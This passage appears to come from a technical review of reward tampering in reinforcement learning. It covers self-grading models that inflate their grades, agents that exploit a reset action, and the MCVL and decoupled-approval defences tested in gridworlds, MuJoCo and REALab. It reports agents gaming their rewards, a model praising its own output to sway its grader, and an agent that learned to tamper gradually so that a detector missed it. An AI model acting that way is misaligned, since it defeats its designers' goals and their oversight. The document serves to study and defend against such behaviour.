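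Suppose a robot fills the jug with probability p and otherwise leaves it empty. A full jug scores 1. An empty jug scores b, which ought to be 0 but which training can change. Then J = p + (1 − p)b, and small changes have these effects:

| p | b | Gain in J from raising p by 0.01 | Gain in J from raising b by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.0090 | 0.0080 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0090 | 0.0095 |
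| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.0010 | 0.0095 |

Scoring failure more generously brings the larger gain whenever p is below b, as in the last two rows. If p and b both follow the gradient at the same rate, a robot that starts at p = 0.20 learns to fill the jug every time, while b rises to about 0.59. If the robot starts at p = 0.05, b reaches 1 when the robot fills the jug only about 70% of the time. An empty jug then scores as much as a full one, so training stops improving the robot.

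The Selfgrade arm contains both terms, although nobody differentiated a reward function in it. The expected reward for a text y is the average grade the model would give it, and the gradient of that average is

∇r_θ(y) = E[g ∇log π_θ(g | y)]

REINFORCE estimates this quantity whenever it includes the words of the grade in its update, as Africa and Ting did.

### What a stop-gradient removes

A stop-gradient treats a computed number as a constant during an update. Applied to r_θ(a), it removes the reward term and leaves the policy term, so in the example b stays at 0.1 and only p changes. Leaving the words of the grade out of the update would have the same effect in a self-grading model. Both self-grading arms trained on those words, the Honest arm using the external score. The experiment therefore shows that tying the reward to the grade inflates the grade, but not how much of that inflation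 a stop-gradient would prevent.

In the example, p and b are separate numbers. When the policy and the reward share layers, an update meant for the policy also moves the reward. Write g₁ for the policy term and g₂ for the reward term. A small step of size η changes the average score of the robot's existing behaviour by about

- η(g₁·g₂ + ‖g₂‖²) with the full gradient
- η g₁·g₂ with a stop-gradient

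The squared length ‖g₂‖² is never negative, so the full gradient contains a constant push towards higher scores. A stop-gradient removes that push. The remaining term can raise or lower the scores, and is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles. Suppose every update that raises p by 0.01 also raises b by 0.005. By the time p has risen from 0.2 to 1, b has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, and an empty jug scores half as much as a full one.

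*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of spillover in networks that estimate values. Unlike a table with a separate entry for each state, a network shares parameters across states, so an update to one state's value also changes the others. A stop-gradient removes an unwanted part of the update, but the states still share parameters.

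Spillover between tasks can be large when a model rewards itself. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and its reward depended on how well its own answers agreed. The model used one set of trainable weights for all the questions and mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise links collapse under majority-vote rewards to coupling between tasks.

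A model can also corrupt this kind of reward when no gradient flows through it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that a policy rewarded for giving its own most frequent answer converges on that answer, whether or not it is right. The update treats the reward as a plain number, but the policy's own samples still determine which answer is rewarded, so a stop-gradient does not prevent the convergence.

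### A shared grader with and without outside labels

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Command R7B to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points". A grader answers yes or no to each item on a checklist, and the reward depends on the share of items that pass. They tested the trained model on IFEval, a benchmark that uses fixed rules to check whether a model followed such instructions, so inflated grades cannot raise the score.

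| Grader during training | IFEval score | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 73.9% | 0 |
| the model being trained, no safeguards | 55.1% | 400 |
| the starting model, kept fixed | 73.8% | 200 |
| the model being trained, with safeguards | 77.0% | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a separate model | 84.0% | 200 |

Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to 55.1% to a grader that drifts towards approving everything. They say this happens because the grader tends to be overconfident about the answers its own network produces most easily, and because the shared objective does not distinguish better answers from more lenient grading. They describe the writer and grader as trained jointly, so we cannot tell from the fall how much of it came from the reward term and how much from drift in shared layers.

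Keeping the starting model fixed as the grader avoided the fall, but the writer didn't improve, which suggests that this grader was too weak to be useful. A shared grader did slightly better with safeguards, which included training the grader on labelled examples, averaging eight votes per item, and penalizing "yes" votes on answers that had failed some part of the checklist. Adding examples from the model's current output also raised the score from 75.6% to 76.3% with three votes per item. But the safeguarded runs stopped at 100 steps, so they don't show that the safeguards would still work at 400.

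If the grader is a separate model, the model being trained can't influence it through shared parameters, but can still influence it through what it writes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model can learn to insert praise of its own output to raise the grader's score, and anchors the reward by basing part of it on a rule-based check.

### A fixed formula with inputs the agent can reset

Metoyer's grid-world agents show what can go wrong when the reward formula is fixed and does not depend on the policy's parameters. Each agent has three needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Its internal reward is the fall in D, the sum of the squared needs. All three needs start at 0.5, so D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. An extra action sets every need to 0, which gives the agent a reward equal to the value of D just before the action.

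The same failures occurred in a second task, KeyCorridorS3R1, where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a ball. PPO solved it in none of 20 runs with the reset action and in all 20 without it. In the key-and-door task, the trained agents kept D between about 0.02 and 0.04 on average and collected 93 to 96% of the maximum reward for relieving needs. They picked up the key in 73 to 92% of episodes but opened the door in 14 to 17%. Their total return was about 0.7, while solutions that used the reset once or twice returned at least 1.46.

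In one setting of the first task, Metoyer compared several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| task reward and needs, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| task reward and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| the same, each reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| the same, each reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| the same, each reset costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

The internal reward helped until the agent could satisfy it directly, and then it was worse than no internal reward. With a reset penalty of 0.1, agents in 7 of the 20 runs still used the reset at least once per episode on average, but they all solved the task. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that nearly random behaviour already collects almost all the available relief, so these frequent rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

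A stop-gradient could not have helped, because this reward has no reward term to remove. Penalizing the reset worked because the designer knew which action it was. Penalizing the jug robot for covering its lens would require a way to detect that it had done so.

### From written grades to shared encoders

For a goal image o_g, a robot with a shared encoder φ_θ has the reward

r_θ(o) = −‖φ_θ(o) − φ_θ(o_g)‖

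If gradients flow through this reward, training can raise it by moving all encodings closer together. Halving every number in every latent vector halves every distance, so a reward of −1 becomes −0.5 even though the robot hasn't moved. Even with a stop-gradient, policy updates that reach the encoder can change the distances. In either case, the evaluation is not fixed, even though the goal image never changes.

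The same algebra applies to grades and distances, but the size of the effect may be very different. A written grade is an action, so the model can try a higher one and get the reward at once. A robot cannot choose its encodings this way, because they change only when an update changes the encoder. The rapid inflation in the Selfgrade arm is therefore poor evidence of how quickly a latent reward would inflate.

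An encoder often has its own training objective. Training it to reconstruct images, for example, would make it less likely to map everything to one vector, much as labelled examples restrained Dash and colleagues' grader. But it would not make the encoder represent the actual water level when a photograph hides it.

Some designs avoid both routes. DreamerV3's policy loss updates only the policy's parameters, and planners such as DINO-WM freeze the encoder. The findings apply most directly to a robot whose policy updates also change the encoder that computes its reward.

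A direct test could use a simulated arm that pushes an object towards a goal image, with the simulator recording the object's true distance from its target. Every arm of the experiment would start with the same encoder and policy:

| Encoder used for the reward | Gradient through the reward | Possible sources of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| separate frozen copy | none | the robot's behaviour only |
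| shared with the policy | stopped | behaviour and drift in shared layers |
| shared with the policy | allowed | behaviour, drift and the reward term |

The experimenters would save the encoder at intervals and use each version to score the same recorded images and goals. Since the recordings never change, any rise in their scores must come from the encoder. If scores rose only when gradients flowed through the reward, that would point to the reward term, while a rise with the gradient stopped would point to the shared layers. Another run with a shared encoder, a stop-gradient and random rewards would show how far the encoder drifts when the reward carries no information about the task.

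The true distances would show whether the drift does any harm. Raising every score by 0.2 doesn't change which action is best, but if the encoder raises only the scores of failures, the agent has less to gain from learning the task.

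## MCVL and decoupled approval: two repairs tested in deep reinforcement learning

Freezing an encoder or stopping a gradient limits how training can change a reward, but neither keeps an agent from learning from a reward it has tampered with. If a robot accidentally covers its lens and receives a reward of 1, an ordinary learning algorithm stores that step and trains on it like any other. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) checks such steps before the agent learns from them. An older method, decoupled approval, lets the agent learn from tampered feedback, but trains it so that tampering doesn't favour the action that caused it. Researchers have tested both methods with neural networks. Their experiments didn't use latent rewards, but they address conditions that a latent reward would also have to meet.

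### How MCVL screens new experience

MCVL wraps around an off-policy learner, which stores its steps in a memory and trains on random samples of them, including steps from older policies. Each step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Besides the usual value function Q, MCVL trains a reward model R that predicts the reward for taking an action in a state. When a new step arrives, the method of Opryshko and colleagues works as follows:

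1. Compare the reward with the prediction. If |r − R(s, a)| is below a threshold, store the step without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent. Train one on the memory alone and the other on the memory plus the new step, for the same number of updates (500 to 10,000, depending on the task).
3. Let both resulting policies act for n steps in a model of the environment, from the same starting states.
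4. Score both with the R and Q that the agent has now, using the average of Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ), where the sum covers the first n steps.
5. Store the new step if the copy that trained on it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise, discard the step and restart the episode.

R and Q stay frozen during the comparison, so the method applies current-utility optimization to the agent's own training data. The long forecast in step 2 is essential because the check was unreliable when Opryshko and colleagues compared policies before and after a single update. The policy changes only once the value function has begun to rate the new behaviour higher, and by then the scorer rates it higher too.

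Suppose the jug robot has learned R from recordings without any tampering. It then discovers a button that adds 5 to its reward at every press, and later the photograph. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the timings used for RIG, the three possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Return from the received reward | MCVL's score if states are images | MCVL's score if states track the water |
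|---|---|---|---|
| open the tap | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| keep pressing the button | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| put up the photograph | 19 | 19 | 0 |

MCVL rejects the button, because R has never learned to value it and the jug stays empty. The photograph's sudden reward may trigger a check, but R has learned from real full jugs that an image of a full jug is worth 1. If the states are images, the photograph therefore scores higher than the tap, and MCVL stores the step. MCVL provides fixed evaluation, but separation has to come from the states it scores.

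MCVL holds even the evaluation fixed only within each check. R keeps training on every step the agent stores, and MCVL accepts ties. Suppose the button works only once the jug is full. A policy that fills the jug and then presses the button would score the same as one that only fills the jug, so the agent would store the button press and R would learn to assign reward to it. A later policy that found a way to press the button without filling the jug might then pass the check.

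### The 2ε guarantee

Opryshko and colleagues assume that each forecast policy's score is within ε of its true return, the return under the reward the designers intended. This ε measures an error in the whole return, unlike the ε in Everitt and Hutter's bound on how much tampering changes a utility. Since each score is off by at most ε, the difference between two scores is off by at most 2ε, so MCVL rejects any step that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε.

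If the model of the environment is exact and the score averages over enough trials, the error satisfies

ε ≤ ε_R (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q

where ε_R is the largest error in any predicted reward and ε_Q the largest error in any predicted value. With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, the settings for most of the gridworlds, the bound is about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. Reward errors of up to 0.01 and value errors of up to 1 would give an ε of at most 0.37, so an accepted step could cost at most 0.74. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the same networks score both policies and many of their errors cancel.

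For the robot whose states are images, the photograph scores 19 but its true return is 0. That makes ε at least 19 and 2ε at least 38, while the highest possible return is 20, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time, and each step in a long series of accepted steps could lower the true return.

### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and on three simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator:

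| Task | Intended behaviour | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | move a box upwards | a cell pays 5, but exploiting it moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | avoid a punishment cell | the cell costs nothing when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | water tomatoes | a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | collect diamonds, not rocks | a switch makes rocks pay 10 |
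| Reacher | move an arm to a target | holding the arm in one small region pays 50 |
| Ant | run forward | hard impacts at speed add a bonus |
| HalfCheetah | run forward | running with the front too low adds a bonus |

Across ten random seeds per task, the ordinary learners exploited the flaws, whereas MCVL performed about as well on all seven tasks as an agent trained on the true reward. With the checks, training took 1.8 times as long on Reacher, 3.0 times as long on Ant and 4.2 times as long on HalfCheetah (272 minutes instead of 65).

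MCVL needs initial data that contain no reward hacking. Opryshko and colleagues collected these data for the gridworlds in versions without the flaw. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely trigger the bonus. Without pretraining on such data, MCVL did no better on Box Moving than the ordinary learner. After 300 steps of pretraining, every run avoided the flaw.

A simpler baseline froze the reward model after pretraining, dropped the check and trained the policy on the frozen model's predictions. It matched the true-reward agent on five of the seven tasks, since a flawed reward cannot corrupt a model that has stopped learning. In Absent Supervisor, nine of the baseline's ten runs scored below the true-reward agent's worst run. The baseline also failed in Tomato Watering, but MCVL had the advantage of a special environment model there, so only Absent Supervisor clearly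 shows that the check helps. In one run on Ant, the baseline's policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model and its true performance collapsed.

Tomato Watering is the task most like the jug example because the bucket changes what the agent sees. In the other six tasks, the reward is misleading but the observations are accurate. MCVL prevented the hack only because Opryshko and colleagues gave it a transition model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they really are. The agent therefore didn't have to learn to know the true state, which is the hardest part of the jug robot's problem.

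Every other main test also used the environment's true dynamics for scoring. One additional experiment, on Box Moving, replaced them with a small network trained on 50 episodes of random movement. MCVL again matched the true-reward agent, so it can work with a learned model when the observations are accurate.

Small changes in appearance could weaken MCVL's check. Raising the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from 1 to 10 changed only what the agent saw, but the agent's reward predictions became inaccurate and MCVL detected harmful steps less consistently. An encoder that produces unfamiliar latent states could cause the same problem for a latent reward.

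Opryshko and colleagues also tested whether penalizing departures from a safe policy could achieve the same result. They took three trained policies (the safe one, one that exploited the flaw and one trained on the true reward) and looked for a penalty weight under which the true-reward policy ranked first. When the policies chose actions randomly but favored those with higher values, such a weight existed for every seed in Absent Supervisor but for none in the other three gridworlds, where a weight strong enough to suppress the exploit also suppressed the legitimate improvement.

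### REALab and decoupled approval

In most simulators, the reward reaches the agent through a channel it cannot tamper with. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push, carry or throw in a 3D world. Moving one block falsifies the feedback for one step, and moving the other falsifies it permanently. The experimenters can compare the number the program wrote with the number the agent read, and they judge the agent by a true return that it never sees.

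Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this platform to test a different repair in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action would be in the current state, including its long-term consequences. Because the rating already accounts for the future, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest rating now, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

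Approval alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, because an action that falsifies its own rating still looks good. Decoupled approval therefore draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. It then updates its policy using only the answer about k:

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇log π(k | s), with d = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

Here α is the step size, δ(s, k) is the supervisor's honest rating, and c(s′) is the amount by which tampering has shifted it. The shift depends on the state that action a produced but not on k. Because a and k are independent, the shift's average contribution to the update is E[c(s′)] · E[∇log π(k | s)]. The second factor is 0, so the average update is the same as it would be with honest ratings.

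Suppose a supervisor gives the tap a rating of 1 and a button a rating of 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. The robot currently chooses each half the time:

| Action rated | Honest rating | Average rating if the robot also takes that action | Average rating if the robot draws its action separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the tap | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| press the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

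Separate draws make both ratings 5 too high, so the tap still leads by 1. The robot may still press the button occasionally, but doing so doesn't teach it to press more often.

This independence is easy to lose by accident, and the first version that Uesato and colleagues built for Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, could still learn to tamper. In periods when the policy favours the button, the agent both presses it and asks about it more often, so high ratings coincide with questions about the button. They fixed this by giving larger updates to actions that the agent rarely asks about. In a two-action test much like the example above, the corrected version favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs. Only 15 runs did so without the correction, and none did with ordinary approval.

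The main test was a task in which the agent collects small apples and then unlocks a door to reach a large one. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
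| approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| rewards the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate measures accidental tampering. The decoupled policy-gradient agent had the same rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from approval itself. An agent that considers only the current rating won't cross a room to reach the blocks, though it will grab them if it happens to pass. Decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering. Each agent's figure is an average of only two training runs.

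The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that wasn't in its training data. But an agent trained against the detector learned to nudge the two blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The reward models for image generators failed in the same way.

The proof for decoupled approval requires tampering to shift every rating equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. If the button in the example raised only its own ratings, its average rating would be 10p, where p is the probability that the robot presses it. The tap would have the higher average only while p stayed below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method could tolerate such actions if they are rare enough, but they do not prove this.

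The ratings must also be accurate. In the experiments they came from a network trained on the true rewards, which is far better informed than most supervisors. A person could disapprove of lifting the photograph without seeing the water, because they are judging the action. But if the photograph were already up, a supervisor who relied on the same camera would believe the jug was full and might disapprove of opening the tap. Decoupling therefore doesn't provide separation either, and it depends on a supervisor who can tell what is really happening.

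Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as a unit test, where failure is a serious warning but success doesn't establish safety. Agents can complete its tasks without noticing the blocks, and the experimenters sometimes had to move the blocks closer before agents discovered tampering. Opryshko and colleagues cite REALab in their 2026 paper but didn't test MCVL on it, so there is no direct comparison of the two repairs.

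### What a full repair would combine

Neither method meets all five conditions for a protected goal, but experiments have tried most of the necessary parts separately:

| Condition | What would supply it | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | recordings in which the agent tampers and then undoes it, or independent sensors | Tomato Watering, with a supplied model |
| Binding | a goal checked against situations where the truth is known | Roger and colleagues' trusted examples, with no agent trying to fool the detector |
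| Action-aware inference | a belief computed from actions as well as images | Tomato Watering, with a supplied model |
| Fixed evaluation | scoring by the present goal and model | MCVL on seven tasks |
| Independent learning | a world model trained only to predict, on data that include tampering | planners such as LeWM, but without recorded tampering |

MCVL protects its reward model by discarding steps that involve tampering, but a world model needs those steps to learn what tampering does. A designer could train the world model on a memory of every step, and train the reward model and the policy on a separate memory of only the accepted steps. The world model could then predict that the photograph leaves the jug empty, without the reward model learning to reward photographs.

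Retraining a world model can change what a reward over its states means. To check for this, a designer could also keep a set of recordings labelled with the jug's weight, including full jugs in plain view and empty ones behind the photograph, and score them again after every update. If an empty jug began to score like a full one, the designer would catch the change before the policy trained on the altered reward. The designer should keep the recordings out of training, because a model fitted to them could pass the test and still fail elsewhere.

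Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when it is confident that the task is complete. Suppose the jug robot is rewarded only if it is at least 99% sure that the jug is full. If it opened a tap that works nine times out of ten and covered its lens before looking, it would be only 90% sure and would get no reward. The robot would have to look at the jug, so it would have a reason to keep the lens clear, whereas Everitt and Hutter's agent was indifferent to whether it was covered. As with Hibbard's design, that reason disappears once the robot has seen a full jug.

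Everitt and colleagues combine a reward over belief states with current-utility optimization, and argue that the resulting agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward function or its inputs. But their argument holds only if the belief states track the task and the reward function reads them correctly, and a learned latent space does not guarantee either condition.

Tomato Watering came closest to testing such a combination, since it paired fixed evaluation with states that tracked the real tomatoes. A next experiment could replace the supplied model with one that the agent learns from its own observations. The training data would have to show the agent using the bucket and then seeing the dry tomatoes again. The experiment could be run with and without a second sensor that the bucket doesn't affect. If MCVL still rejected the bucket without the second sensor, the model would have learned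 from experience to distinguish the tomatoes' real condition from their appearance. If MCVL succeeded only with the second sensor, that would suggest the original view was not enough for this model to learn the distinction.
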